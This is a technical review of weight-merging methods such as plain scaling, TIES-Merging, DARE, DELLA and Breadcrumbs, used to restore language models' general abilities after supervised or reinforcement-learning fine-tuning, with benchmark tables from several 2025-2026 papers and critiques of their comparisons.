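DARE and DELLA also need several random seeds. If scores have a standard deviation of 2 points across seeds, averaging 16 merges reduces the standard error to half a point. Trimming and Breadcrumbs produce the same weights every time, but scores for any method can still vary if the test samples the model's answers.

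The settings must be chosen on different questions from those used for the reported scores. Breadcrumbs with three values for each of its three settings gives 27 merges to choose from, while plain scaling with five values of λ gives five. If all the merges were equally good and each score had an independent error of 1.5 points, the best of the 27 would score about 3.0 points too high on average and the best of the five about 1.7, so Breadcrumbs would look 1.3 points better. Merges tested on the same questions share some of their error, which makes the bias smaller, but scoring the chosen merges on fresh questions removes it. Trying the same number of settings for each method also makes the search fairer.

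### How one developer chose among the methods

Liquid AI's *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of small models for phones and laptops, the largest with 8.3 billion weights. The developers trained the models with SFT, then on preference pairs, and then merged candidate models. They implemented weighted averaging, task arithmetic, TIES-Merging, DARE with and without sign election, and DELLA. These merges combined several fine-tunes rather than merging one reinforcement-learning model back into its base, and none of the training was RLVR.

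Because merging takes little compute, the developers applied different methods in parallel, scored the results with their own test program, and kept the best checkpoints. The program covers public benchmarks of knowledge, instruction following, mathematics and use of several languages. It handles some of the measurement problems above well. It looks for the answer in several formats, because small models often fail tests by formatting answers badly, and it asks each question in GPQA, a set of hard science questions, ten times with the options in different orders.

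Liquid AI gives formulas for all the methods, and two details matter when reusing them for a single model. The TIES-Merging formula divides by the weights of the models that agree on a sign, so the weight cancels when there is only one model, as it does under normalization in mergekit. The DELLA formula ranks changes within a whole layer, while the original method ranks them within each row.

The merging code also keeps each tensor's original number format, so the rounding problem could affect the merge if the files are in bfloat16. Preference training used about 700,000 conversations, two passes and batches of 2,048, which makes roughly 680 steps, while the learning rate fell from 0.0000008 to 0.00000008. If each step moved a weight by about the learning rate in a random direction, the weight would typically end up 0.000013 from its starting value. For a weight near 0.01, that is less than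 a quarter of the gap between neighboring bfloat16 values. Most such weights would round back to their old values, and nearly all the rest would move to a neighboring value. Merging that stage back into the SFT model with λ = 0.3 would then erase almost all of its changes to these weights. Updates in a consistent direction would survive better, since they could add up to about 0.0003.

The report has no scores for the separate merging methods or the unmerged candidates, and it does not name the method or settings used for any released model. The published results, such as 82.41 percent on GSM8K for the 2.6-billion-weight model, therefore reflect the whole training process. They also come from the test program the developers used to pick the merges, so if the benchmarks overlapped, picking merges this way probably raised the scores slightly.

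## Comparisons of the pruning rules on supervised fine-tunes

In *Locate-then-Merge*, Yu and Ananiadou (2025) ran the closest direct test of merging back. They took language models fine-tuned with supervision to answer questions about images, and merged each one back into its text-only base using plain scaling, trimming, Breadcrumbs, DARE and DELLA. No pruning rule clearly beat plain scaling, and DARE and DELLA, which rescale the weight differences they keep, recovered little or no language ability.

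### Five methods on one fine-tune

In an image-reading model of this kind, an encoder turns the picture into numbers, a connector converts those numbers into input for the language model, and the language model writes the answer. Training on images changes the connector and the language model. Yu and Ananiadou used mergekit to merge only the language model's weights and left the encoder and connector as they were. They tested Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B on seven language benchmarks and six image benchmarks.

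The base row in the table is the original language model placed behind the trained encoder and connector. With a single fine-tune, TIES-Merging reduces to trimming.

| Version | Llama, language | Llama, images | Mistral, language | Mistral, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 62.91 | 48.63 | 56.89 | 32.53 |
| Fine-tuned | 57.14 | 64.76 | 55.40 | 63.07 |
| Plain scaling | 61.39 | 63.90 | 56.86 | 63.16 |
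| TIES-Merging | 62.43 | 62.19 | 57.60 | 62.57 |
| Breadcrumbs | 60.20 | 64.60 | 57.46 | 62.53 |
| DARE | 56.91 | 64.93 | 55.74 | 63.13 |
| DELLA | 55.60 | 64.12 | 53.63 | 62.27 |

On Llama, plain scaling regained 74 percent of the lost language score and kept 95 percent of the gain on images. Trimming regained 92 percent and kept 84 percent, while Breadcrumbs regained 53 percent and kept 99 percent. These could easily be three points on one trade-off curve. A plain merge might match trimming with a slightly smaller λ and Breadcrumbs with a slightly larger one, but the main results include only one plain merge per model.

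Half of Llama's language loss came from GSM8K, where the score fell from 75.6 to 55.2. Plain scaling raised it to 66.2 and trimming to 70.8, while DARE left it at 54.2. On the image tests, the whole loss from plain scaling came from GQA, which tests reasoning about what a picture contains and where the score fell from 66.0 to 59.8. The other five scores together rose slightly.

Mistral's average language loss was only 1.5 points, because its score on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, rose by 7.2 points during the image training. Its scores on the other six tests all fell. Plain scaling regained 55 percent of the loss on those six, trimming 85 percent, Breadcrumbs 78 percent and DARE 14 percent, while DELLA made the loss about two thirds larger. Mistral's results are the best for pruning in the comparison, although trimming and Breadcrumbs scored about 0.6 points lower than plain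 scaling on images.

The small differences among plain scaling, trimming and Breadcrumbs may be due to chance. Every benchmark score is a multiple of 0.2, which suggests 500 questions per test. If one model is right and the other wrong on a tenth of the questions, the difference between their seven-test averages has a standard error of about half a point. The 4.5-point gap between plain scaling and DARE on Llama is far too large to be chance.

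The image scores also depend on whether a model accepts the task and answers in the expected form. With the trained encoder attached, the original Mistral scored zero on the multiple-choice test ScienceQA and 3.4 on GQA. In Yu and Ananiadou's examples, a model replies that it cannot see the image, or names an animal that is not among the choices. Part of the gain on images therefore comes from learning to respond properly to the task. A merge may need only a small share of the weight difference to keep this behavior, which would help explain why plain scaling did so well here.

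### Why DARE recovered nothing

As derived earlier, DARE with λ = 1 adds random noise to the fine-tune and does not move the model towards its base. The results fit this closely, with the DARE merges performing almost the same as the fine-tunes. On Llama, the merge scored within 1.0 point of the fine-tune on all 13 benchmarks. On Mistral, it scored within 0.4 points on 12 of them and 2.4 points higher on GSM8K.

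The settings support this reading only indirectly. Yu and Ananiadou specify that DARE and DELLA rescale the kept entries and that the other methods do not, but they never state λ. For plain scaling, λ can't have been 1, because the merge would have returned the fine-tune exactly. If DARE had used the same smaller λ, its average output in each layer would have matched the plain merge's, and some language ability should have come back. To produce the reported scores, the noise would have had to cancel that recovery almost exactly, on test after test, without affecting the image scores.

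More likely, DARE ran at full strength and plain scaling did not, which can happen in mergekit if normalization is on for one method and off for the other. If so, the comparison is weak evidence of how DARE performs at a well-chosen λ, though it confirms that DARE at full strength does not restore lost ability.

The close match also suggests that the drop rate was mild. The paper describes DARE as dropping 99 percent of the entries, but the mathematics models that Deng and colleagues tested scored zero on GSM8K at that rate.

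DELLA's losses are harder to explain. It scored below the fine-tune on 13 of the 14 language results and tied on the other, so the losses are probably not due to chance. At the same average drop rate, however, DELLA should add less noise than DARE. The two merges may have used different densities, or DELLA may have run with a larger effective λ. Yu and Ananiadou attribute the losses to indiscriminate dropping or excessive rescaling, without separating the two.

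On Llama, language scores for trimming and Breadcrumbs fell steadily as the density rose, as expected. Language scores for DARE and DELLA stayed below the fine-tune's at every density. Image scores for every method were lowest at a density of 0.1, where trimming removes most of the changes and DARE adds noise about three times as long as the weight difference. They rose at higher densities, then fell again.

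The same charts include a curve for plain scaling. Plain scaling has no density, so the horizontal axis presumably shows λ for that curve. If so, the charts include the plain merges at several strengths that a fair comparison needs, but Yu and Ananiadou do not use them to compare the methods at equal image scores.

### Restoring whole neurons

Yu and Ananiadou propose an alternative, Neuron-Fusion, that selects whole neurons instead of single weights. A neuron here is a row or column of a weight matrix, and its change score is the sum of the absolute changes in its weights. A few neurons changed far more than the rest in both the attention and the feed-forward layers. They hypothesize that these few neurons hold the new visual skill, while small changes spread over many neurons damage language ability.

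The method has three steps:

1. Rank the neurons by change score and mark the top M percent.
2. Weaken the whole weight difference with an existing method, such as trimming to a density of K percent.
3. Restore the marked neurons, either by putting back all their changes or by enlarging their surviving changes until the change score returns to its old value.

Suppose a marked neuron has changes of 4, 3, 2 and 1, for a score of 10, and trimming keeps only the 4. Replacement restores all four changes, while rescaling multiplies the 4 by 2.5 to get a single change of 10. The same kind of enlargement ruined trimmed merges earlier, but here it applies only to some neurons, with a separate factor for each. Replacement had a better average score than rescaling in all four direct comparisons.

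The best version on both models combined replacement with plain scaling, which doesn't prune. It scored 61.89 on language and 63.90 on images with Llama, and 57.80 and 62.73 with Mistral. In effect, this version uses λ = 1 for the marked neurons and a smaller λ for all the others.

This version of Neuron-Fusion beat the best existing method's average across the language and image scores by 0.25 points on Llama and 0.19 on Mistral, both less than the likely error. Only two of the five versions beat plain scaling on Llama, and only this one beat trimming on Mistral.

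The evidence for the hypothesis also doesn't separate the choice of neurons from the amount of the fine-tune restored. With trimming at a density of 20 percent, image scores rose sharply as M went from 0 to 30 percent and then declined, while language scores fell gradually. On ScienceQA, the trimmed merge answered 7 percent of the questions correctly, and restoring the top 30 percent of neurons raised this to 52.6 percent. But restoring that many neurons can also raise the density from 20 to as much as 44 percent, so the merge keeps more of the fine-tune. Showing that the choice of neurons matters would require a comparison with a merge that restores the same number of random neurons, or one that trims less.

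### Merging to regain reasoning

The evidence for plain scaling is stronger in a case where fine-tuning makes a model lose a habit. A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers, but human-written solutions rarely include working, so supervised training on them teaches the model to skip it. In *Leveraging Instruction Tuning and Merging for Reasoning Model Adaptation*, Feng, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) trained four reasoning models on answers without working, for Rust programming and text summarization, and merged each one back into its original. RLVR helped to produce two of the originals, Olmo3 7B and Apriel 15B, but all the weight differences come from supervised training.

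They chose the largest λ at which the model began to reason on every one of several hundred held-out prompts. To check this, they generated only the first few tokens of each response, and they did not grade any answers. The search added about five minutes to each training run and cost roughly 25 cents.

The general score in the table is the average of three benchmarks that cover mathematics, instruction following and hard science questions.

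| Model and task | Target: original | Target: fine-tuned | Target: merged | General: original | General: fine-tuned | General: merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenThinker 7B, Rust | 56.9 | 57.3 | 60.7 | 45.4 | 32.9 | 46.0 |
| OpenThinker 7B, summaries | 83.8 | 91.6 | 88.2 | 46.9 | 20.0 | 45.0 |
| Qwen R1-D 7B, Rust | 30.6 | 50.1 | 41.6 | 51.0 | 48.6 | 50.8 |
| Qwen R1-D 7B, summaries | 78.3 | 81.3 | 79.3 | 51.9 | 46.0 | 49.9 |
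| Apriel 15B, Rust | 62.8 | 63.6 | 66.5 | 56.9 | 56.5 | 59.4 |
| Apriel 15B, summaries | 95.6 | 94.0 | 97.0 | 58.4 | 43.4 | 57.7 |

Merging restored almost all general ability in most rows, but it sometimes removed much of the gain from fine-tuning. Qwen R1-D, for example, kept only 56 percent of its gain in Rust and a third of its gain in summarizing. In three of the six rows, the merged model beat both parents on the target task, probably because it could both reason and apply what it had learned.

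Olmo3 is missing from the table because it still reasoned after fine-tuning, so the procedure chose λ = 1 and returned the fine-tune unchanged. It did so even though training on summaries had lowered the model's general score from 61.6 to 58.6. Checking for reasoning takes little compute, but it doesn't detect other losses.

Fine-tuning left some of the seemingly lost ability intact. After training on Rust, OpenThinker's score on MATH500, a set of competition mathematics problems, fell from 82.8 to 46.4. When Feng and colleagues prevented the fine-tuned model from leaving its reasoning section empty, the score returned to 82.4 with no change to the weights. After training on summaries, doing the same raised the score only from 14.7 to 44.6, whereas merging raised it to 83.3. Forcing the model to reason also cut its Rust score to 43.2, so it could not replace the merge.

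The choice of scaling factor λ depended on how much training had changed the weights. Across seven training configurations for OpenThinker, more epochs, higher learning rates and smaller batches nearly always led to a smaller λ. Reasoning usually collapsed abruptly once λ passed a threshold that differed between models. An engineer therefore can't safely reuse another model's λ, or assume that a value midway between a good one and a bad one will give intermediate performance.

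Stopping training early was no substitute for pruning. In five of the six settings where reasoning disappeared, it began to disappear within the first quarter of training. The last checkpoints before that point had target scores averaging 7.1 points below the full fine-tune on Rust and 11.3 below on summaries.

On OpenThinker's Rust fine-tune, Feng and colleagues also tried TIES-Merging and spherical interpolation, which moves between two models along an arc instead of a straight line. The changes are relative to the original model.

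| Method | Rust | General score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain scaling | +3.79 | +0.60 |
| Spherical interpolation | +3.93 | +2.28 |
| TIES-Merging | +3.23 | +1.52 |

Trimming lost 0.6 points in Rust and gained 0.9 points in general ability. Spherical interpolation, which drops nothing, did better than trimming on both. These results come from one model and one task, and Feng and colleagues regard the three methods as showing the same trend. They did not test DARE, DELLA or Breadcrumbs.

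### Merging many public fine-tunes

A larger comparison, *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, offers apparent evidence against pruning. It tested whether a merged model could beat its base model in general ability. The study collected twelve public fine-tunes for each of four base models, merged between two and twelve at a time, and scored the results on 16 benchmarks. Most of the fine-tunes appear to be supervised, though a few are not, such as a medical model trained with GRPO.

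The table gives the average change in accuracy from the base, in points, over all four base models.

| Fine-tunes merged | Task arithmetic | TIES-Merging |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.02 | +0.11 |
| 4 | +0.50 | +0.14 |
| 8 | +0.87 | +0.17 |
| 12 | +1.02 | +0.13 |

Before merging, the fine-tunes scored an average of 1.1 points below their base models, and only a quarter of them scored higher. Task arithmetic, which does not prune, was the only method that improved reliably as more models were merged. But TIES-Merging was slightly ahead of it with two models, which is the case closest to merging a single fine-tune back into its base.

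The two methods also ran at very different strengths. The researchers used λ = 1 for task arithmetic but λ = 0.1 for TIES-Merging, keeping the largest 10 percent of changes, because TIES-Merging lost accuracy at larger values. At λ = 0.1, the merged model stays close to the base and is unlikely to gain or lose much.

Task arithmetic tolerated λ = 1 mainly because normalization was on, which turned the sum of the differences into an average. The differences were nearly perpendicular, and the average of twelve perpendicular differences of equal length is only 29 percent as long as one of them. With normalization on, accuracy hardly changed for λ from 0.1 to 1.9, but with it off, accuracy fell quickly as λ rose.

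The density test is more informative about pruning itself. With all twelve models merged, TIES-Merging did best when it kept either very few or nearly all of the changes, and worst in between. The researchers chose a density of 10 percent over the equally good high densities because keeping everything makes the method almost the same as task arithmetic. They suggest that trimming and sign election leave large, unrelated changes that no longer cancel one another. This explanation does not apply to merging a single fine-tune back into its base, because there are no other models' changes to cancel. The researchers also did not measure how much of each specialist's target gain survived, or test DARE, DELLA or Breadcrumbs.

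### Alternatives to a single merge

None of the merges that Verma and colleagues tried on their product recommender after training kept both skills. Their method, ORBIT, merges during training instead. Whenever more than about 0.7 percent of the weights have changed sign, it averages the model equally with the original. Soup-to-Go, the main competing method, does the same averaging at fixed intervals. The next table shows each method at whichever of two settings better balanced the two skills. The last column is the share of purchases that appeared among the model's ten suggestions.

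| Data and base model | Method | Text score | Recommendation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sports, 1B | Original | 35.72 | 0 |
| | Fine-tuned | 15.52 | 3.76 |
| | Soup-to-Go | 30.27 | 2.15 |
| | ORBIT | 28.95 | 2.58 |
| Toys, 1B | Soup-to-Go | 28.55 | 4.36 |
| | ORBIT | 30.98 | 4.40 |
| Beauty, 1B | Soup-to-Go | 26.44 | 3.64 |
| | ORBIT | 30.47 | 3.90 |
| Sports, 4B | Soup-to-Go | 48.12 | 2.54 |
| | ORBIT | 47.94 | 2.58 |

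On the Sports data, ORBIT regained about two thirds of the lost text ability and kept about two thirds of the recommendation skill. It did better on both measures for Toys and Beauty. On the larger model, where each method had only one setting, the two methods were practically tied. Most of the benefit seems to come from averaging repeatedly, and less from using distance to decide when to average. A penalty on the distance from the original weights recovered almost no text ability at the one strength listed in the table.

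Verma and colleagues also tried triggering the averaging by the ordinary length of the weight difference. A limit of 50 preserved the text score almost perfectly but left only a third of the recommendation skill, while a limit of 500 lost nearly all the text ability. A limit between the two may work better. ORBIT was not compared with any pruning rule, and it cannot be applied to a finished fine-tune.

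*HyperRepair* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) repairs a finished fine-tune without changing its weights. It adds a small side network, about 0.13 percent of the model's size, that corrects the model's internal state just before it outputs each token. A gate scales this correction according to the prompt, so that it acts on general questions but not on the specialised task. A second network, trained on repairs for nine other fine-tunes of the same base, generates the side network for a new fine-tune in under a minute.

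The main test covered three supervised fine-tunes each of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, trained to classify contract clauses, recognize voice-assistant requests or answer questions about a passage. After repair, the models kept 99.5 percent of the fine-tunes' average score on those tasks. The table gives the average over 15 general benchmarks.

| Version | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
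| Base | 63.3 | 57.1 |
| Fine-tuned | 54.0 | 45.3 |
| Forgetting-aware pruning | 57.0 | 46.6 |
| HyperRepair | 61.2 | 51.2 |

The pruning baseline is Huang and colleagues' rule, which favors changes to large base weights. It regained about a third of the loss on Qwen and a ninth on Llama, whereas in their own tests it restored general ability almost completely. HyperRepair beat it by 4.2 and 4.6 points, respectively. The strongest baseline on Llama was CorDA, which sets up fine-tuning to preserve knowledge, and HyperRepair beat it by 2.5 points. The baselines did not include plain scaling, TIES-Merging, DARE, DELLA or Breadcrumbs.

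Unlike merging, HyperRepair also learned from labelled training questions for the same general benchmarks. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the repaired Qwen models scored 55.7 to 70.4, while the base scored 51.4. Some of the apparent recovery is therefore new learning, and HyperRepair's leads over pruning overstate how much better it restores abilities lost in fine-tuning.

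## Tests on models trained by reinforcement learning

Two experiments from 2026 come close to merging a single reinforcement-learning model back into its base. Both kept much of the target gain after discarding a large part of the weight difference. Neither used DARE, DELLA or Breadcrumbs, and neither compared its edit with plain scaling. The other tests merged two or more reinforcement-learning models, and their results conflict on how well this works.

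### Adding only the changes that no other agent made

In one experiment in *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models*, the researchers took the coding, tool-use and memory agents one at a time, kept only the agent's changes to weights that the other two had left unchanged, and added those changes to the shared base. This is merging back with λ = 1 and an unusual pruning rule, which selects entries by whether the other models changed them instead of by the size of the change.

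| Agent | Weights changed in training | Share of those changes unique to the agent | Weights changed after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 3.2% | 6.3% | 0.2% |
| Tool use | 46.2% | 40.8% | 18.8% |
| Memory | 54.3% | 47.5% | 25.8% |

Each pruned merge clearly improved scores on the agent's own tasks, while scores in the other two domains barely fell and sometimes rose. When the researchers cut the same changes to a third of their size, performance on the agent's own tasks fell sharply.

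The experiment shows that a reinforcement-learning model can lose about half of its changes, or over 90 percent in the coding agent's case, and still be much better than its base at the target task. It doesn't show that the unique changes are special, which would require comparisons with a merge that keeps the same number of randomly chosen changes and with a plain merge that has the same target gain.

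There was also little damage to repair. The next table averages the four main tests in each domain for the complete, unpruned agents.

| Model | Coding | Tool use | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 32.3 | 55.2 | 58.6 |
| Coding agent | 40.7 | 52.3 | 55.0 |
| Tool-use agent | 35.5 | 73.6 | 53.3 |
| Memory agent | 40.8 | 53.6 | 78.9 |

The agents lost between 1.6 and 5.3 points outside their own domains, except in coding, where all of them improved. The memory agent did as well at coding as the coding agent. Two of the tool-use tests seem to have only 16 and 24 questions, judging by the steps between their scores, so the smaller losses may be due to chance. On the instruction-following test IFEval, all three agents scored at least as high as the base model on nearly every measure.

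An engineer with only one fine-tune can't apply this rule directly, because identifying the unique changes requires other fine-tunes of the same base. If the base is popular, public fine-tunes could work.

### Keeping the strongest directions of the update

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Rewiring for Exploration, Purification, and Model Merging*, edited single reinforcement-learning models using the singular directions of their weight matrices. For each matrix in the attention and feed-forward layers, the method has five steps:

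1. Find the base matrix's output directions U and input directions V.
2. Subtract the base from the fine-tuned matrix to get δ.
3. Split δ into its own singular parts and keep only the k strongest.
4. Express this reduced difference in the base's directions as M = Uᵀ × δₖ × V, which discards anything outside them.
5. Add U × M × Vᵀ to the base matrix.

A diagonal entry of M strengthens or weakens the base's existing connection between an input direction and an output direction, while an off-diagonal entry links an input direction to a different output direction. Zhang and colleagues believe that reinforcement learning mostly makes off-diagonal links, so that the model combines skills it already had.

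The method does not prune individual weights, and the final step usually changes nearly every weight in the matrix. The paper's figure of 0.58 percent is the size of M, reported as 9.0 million numbers, as a share of a model with 1.5 billion weights.

That size doesn't fit the algorithm as written, which uses only the base's k strongest directions. At the 1 percent setting, M would then be about 15 × 15 for each of the model's 196 matrices, or about 44,000 numbers in total. The reported size fits a version that uses all of the base's directions. For a square matrix, step 4 of that version would discard nothing, leaving all the discarding to step 3. This reading would also remove a conflict with Zhu and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning mostly avoids the base's strongest directions.

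The table shows accuracy averaged over the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, a mathematics competition with 30 problems a year. Each model answered every problem 32 times.

| Fine-tuned model | Rank kept (k) | Base | Fine-tuned | Edited | Gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR, 1.5B | 1% | 27.8 | 34.9 | 34.6 | 95% |
| POLARIS, 4B | 10% | 68.0 | 77.0 | 75.1 | 79% |
| OLMo-3.1-Think, 32B | 1% | 72.7 | 77.7 | 77.0 | 87% |
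| OLMo-3.1-RL-Zero-Math, 7B | 30% | 20.8 | 43.5 | 42.8 | 97% |

Zhang and colleagues say the edit preserves over 99 percent of the fine-tuned model's performance, based on final scores. By the same measure, the unedited 32B base already has 94 percent. The edit kept 79 to 97 percent of the gain from fine-tuning. The researchers also chose k as the smallest rank that matched the fine-tuned model, apparently on the same problems, which may inflate the results slightly.

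Their most useful control leaves out step 4 and adds the k strongest parts of δ directly to the base. On the 32B model, this scored 75.5 on AIME 2025, against 75.2 for the full method. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, it scored 68.2, compared with 69.1 for the full method, 67.6 for the fine-tuned model and 64.8 for the base. A simple low-rank approximation therefore keeps most of the gain. This is compatible with Mukherjee and colleagues' finding that the updates are almost full rank, because even very weak directions count toward rank.

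The base model's directions seem to matter more on the 1.5B model. Replacing them with random directions lowered the AIME 2024 score from 40.2 to 36.7. Keeping only the off-diagonal entries of M gave 38.5. Keeping only the diagonal gave 30.7, which is below the base model's 31.7.

Reinforcement learning can make a model more reliable on typical problems while reducing the number it can solve at all in many attempts, so the experiments also tested for this loss. In 256 attempts at each of the 30 AIME 2024 problems, the edited DeepScaleR solved 26 at least once and the fine-tuned model solved 25. The edited DeepScaleR moved ahead of its fine-tuned version after two attempts per problem, and the edited 32B model did so after four. These results hint that the edit restored some variety, but a difference of one problem is too small to establish it.

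There is less evidence about other general abilities. After editing, the 32B model's IFEval score went from 92.4 to 92.1 and its LiveCodeBench score improved, but its reinforcement learning had included both instruction following and coding, along with mathematics and chat. The edit also raised six of seven agent scores for an unnamed in-house coding model, and the average change across all seven was a gain of 2.5 points. Zhang and colleagues do not say whether that model's post-training was reinforcement learning.

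The method worked less well on models that had been trained for a long time. JustRL, a small mathematics model trained for more than 4,000 steps, scored about 52 percent on AIME 2024 before the edit and 43 percent after. Coding models trained by reinforcement learning directly from a base model also lost more performance, possibly because they had to learn new conventions for input and output. Another coding model, which had already learned those conventions through supervised training, kept its full performance after the edit.

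Saving the merged model in bfloat16 could distort such a small edit, because bfloat16 rounds more coarsely than FP16. Zhang and colleagues therefore did the calculations in 32 bits and stored the models in FP16.

### Dilution when several agents are averaged

*Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models* is mainly about combining agents. It argues that ordinary merging weakens models trained by reinforcement learning by diluting their changes. If only one of three agents changed a weight, averaging them cuts that change to a third of its size, even though no other change conflicts with it. Such weights are common when the differences are sparse.

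Dilution can't arise with one fine-tune. An engineer may still choose to shrink its weight difference with λ, but the test with changes cut to a third suggests that shrinking it too much may hurt performance. That test applied λ = 1/3 only to the unique changes, so it doesn't show how a complete weight difference would perform at that strength.

Their remedy, Reinforced Agent Merging (RAM), averages a weight only over the agents that changed it and leaves a unique change at full size. A variant called RAM+ also enlarges each agent's unique changes by

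1 + 0.1 × min(shared changes / unique changes, 2)

to make up for what averaging takes from the shared ones. The factor is 1.2 for the coding agent and about 1.1 for the other two. With a single agent there are no shared changes, so the factor is 1 and both versions simply return the fine-tuned model, apart from resetting changes of at most 0.00001.

The results below come from merging three agents. The last two columns give the share of instructions followed on IFEval under its more lenient scoring.

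| Version | 12 agent tests, Qwen2.5-7B | IFEval, Qwen2.5-7B | IFEval, Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 48.70 | 69.18 | 69.90 |
| Task arithmetic | 58.28 | 70.74 | 68.82 |
| TIES-Merging | 60.02 | 71.34 | 58.75 |
| DARE + task arithmetic | 63.33 | 70.38 | 59.11 |
| DARE + TIES-Merging | 62.47 | 69.42 | 58.63 |
| RAM | 64.82 | 70.62 | 67.39 |
| RAM+ | 66.55 | 69.18 | 66.19 |

On Llama, all three merges that used TIES-Merging or DARE lost over ten points in instruction following. RAM lost 2.5 points, and task arithmetic, which prunes no weight differences, lost 1.1. The separate Llama agents had lost 1.3 to 2.3 points before merging, so most of the loss in the three pruned merges came from merging rather than reinforcement learning.

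This is a reason for caution about pruning, but the comparison does not isolate pruning's effect. The researchers searched for the best λ and density for each method and do not list the values they chose, so the pruned merges may have run at much higher strength. TIES-Merging's lenient score of 58.75 is also lower than its strict score of 58.87, which is inconsistent because the lenient check should accept every answer that the strict one does. TIES-Merging lost 4.4 points by strict scoring, and DARE with TIES-Merging lost 9.8.

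Wang, Long and colleagues (2026) provide a clearer case of dilution in *To Mix or To Merge*. They applied supervised fine-tuning to Qwen3-4B-Base, then used GRPO to train five specialists from the resulting model, in mathematics, coding, science, instruction following and tool use. The supervised model averaged 48.0 on nine benchmarks. Averaging the five specialists' weights, which scales each specialist's weight difference to a fifth, raised this to 53.7. Task arithmetic reached 60.2 and TIES-Merging 61.0.

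### Opposite findings about merging

*Sparsity Curse* concludes that models trained by RLVR merge badly, while Ren, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Enough Is as Good as a Feast*, conclude that they merge better than supervised fine-tunes. The two teams set up their main tests differently:

| | *Sparsity Curse* | Ren and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Public models from various developers | Models the researchers trained themselves |
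| Size | 1.5B and 7B | 3B, 8B and 24B |
| Typical pair | Two mathematics models | Two models with different skills |
| Comparison | Average score of the two parents | Each specialist's score on its own task |
| DARE drop rate | 0.2 for 1.5B, 0.9 for 7B | Apparently 0.2 |

The next table shows scores from *Sparsity Curse*, averaged over three pairs of reinforcement-learning models at each size. MATH is the harder of the two tests.

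| Version | 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5B, MATH | 7B, GSM8K | 7B, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 57.2 | 33.9 | 86.0 | 71.5 |
| Average of the parents | 64.4 | 61.1 | 87.5 | 76.7 |
| Plain averaging | 55.6 | 47.7 | 81.3 | 62.4 |
| Task arithmetic | 64.7 | 50.8 | 79.1 | 55.6 |
| TIES-Merging | 61.2 | 50.2 | 77.2 | 58.4 |
| DARE | 59.0 | 50.0 | 82.3 | 62.3 |
| The paper's own method | 68.5 | 59.2 | 85.8 | 69.3 |

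At 7B, every merge by an existing method scored below the base on both tests. At 1.5B, all the merges beat the base on MATH, and only some fell below it on GSM8K. Where two models moved a weight in opposite directions, the paper's own method keeps the more influential change, judging influence by how strongly the weight affects the model's output. It did much better than the existing methods, but at 7B its MATH score was still below the base's for every pair of models.

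Supervised models differ clearly from reinforcement-learning models only at 7B, where merging two supervised models raised scores. At 1.5B, every merge of the supervised pair scored 3.7 to 14.4 points below the parents' average on MATH, a range that overlaps with the losses of the reinforcement-learning pairs.

Ren and colleagues trained two sets of Llama-3.1-8B specialists, one with GRPO and the other with SFT, for mathematics, programming, instruction following, logic puzzles and ranking search results. They then merged the specialists in pairs. The first two columns show averages across all five skills.

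| Version | SFT | Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning, puzzles only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmerged specialists | 65.1 | 72.2 | 85.2 |
| Plain averaging | 47.9 | 60.1 | 37.8 |
| Task arithmetic, λ = 0.7 | 50.6 | 66.2 | 60.7 |
| TIES-Merging | 49.9 | 67.1 | 64.6 |
| DARE + TIES-Merging | 50.0 | 67.1 | 65.0 |

The unmerged SFT average here is recalculated from the five scores because the paper's figure of 61.5 does not match them. The correction makes the supervised models' losses larger, which strengthens the paper's conclusion.

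The gap was widest for instruction following. In a test with three of the skills, TIES-Merging lowered the reinforcement-learning specialist's score from 90.0 to 89.8 and the supervised specialist's from 63.9 to 47.7. The paper gives the supervised specialist's loss as 28.7 percent, but the loss calculated from these scores is 25.4 percent. Models trained with PPO and with REINFORCE++, another reinforcement-learning algorithm, lost 2 to 3 percent. The overall pattern was similar for the 3B and 24B models.

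Merging did not always preserve skills learned by reinforcement learning, though. Plain averaging cut the puzzle score by more than half. It also halves each specialist's changes, while the methods that did better kept them closer to full strength. Task arithmetic scaled them by 0.7, and TIES-Merging can keep a change whole if only one model made it. The puzzle results may therefore depend more on the strength of the changes than on pruning. Merging the puzzle specialist alone into its base at λ = 0.5 would show how much of the loss came from shrinking its changes and how much from the other specialist.

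### Why the reinforcement-learning models merged better

Ren and colleagues attribute the advantage mainly to smaller updates. For mathematics, the weight difference had a length of 6.50 after SFT, 2.36 after SFT on the model's own correct answers, and 0.78 after reinforcement learning. They also found that reinforcement learning changed 21 to 25 percent of the weights by more than 0.00001, compared with 74 to 80 percent for SFT.

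They offer a theoretical reason why the updates should shrink during training. Reinforcement learning multiplies each answer's gradient by its advantage, which is its reward minus the average reward for the question. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and the model is right with probability q, the average size of the advantage is

2 × q × (1 − q)

This value is 0.50 when the model gets half its answers right and 0.095 when it gets 95 percent right. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which slows the decline but doesn't prevent it. SFT has no such factor and keeps pushing the model towards the example answers.

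The argument probably explains only part of the gap in length, because Adam's rescaling of the gradients would offset much of a gradual decline in their size, and the supervised runs used a learning rate five times as high. A shorter weight difference makes a model easier to combine with others, but it doesn't make it easier to separate what the training improved from what it damaged.

The angle between updates does not settle the dispute either. *Sparsity Curse* argues that nearly perpendicular updates can make merging fail because the models have found unrelated solutions. Ren and colleagues think updates that point in unrelated directions can help merging succeed, since one model's changes do not undo another's. Averaging two perpendicular updates halves the strength of each along its own direction.

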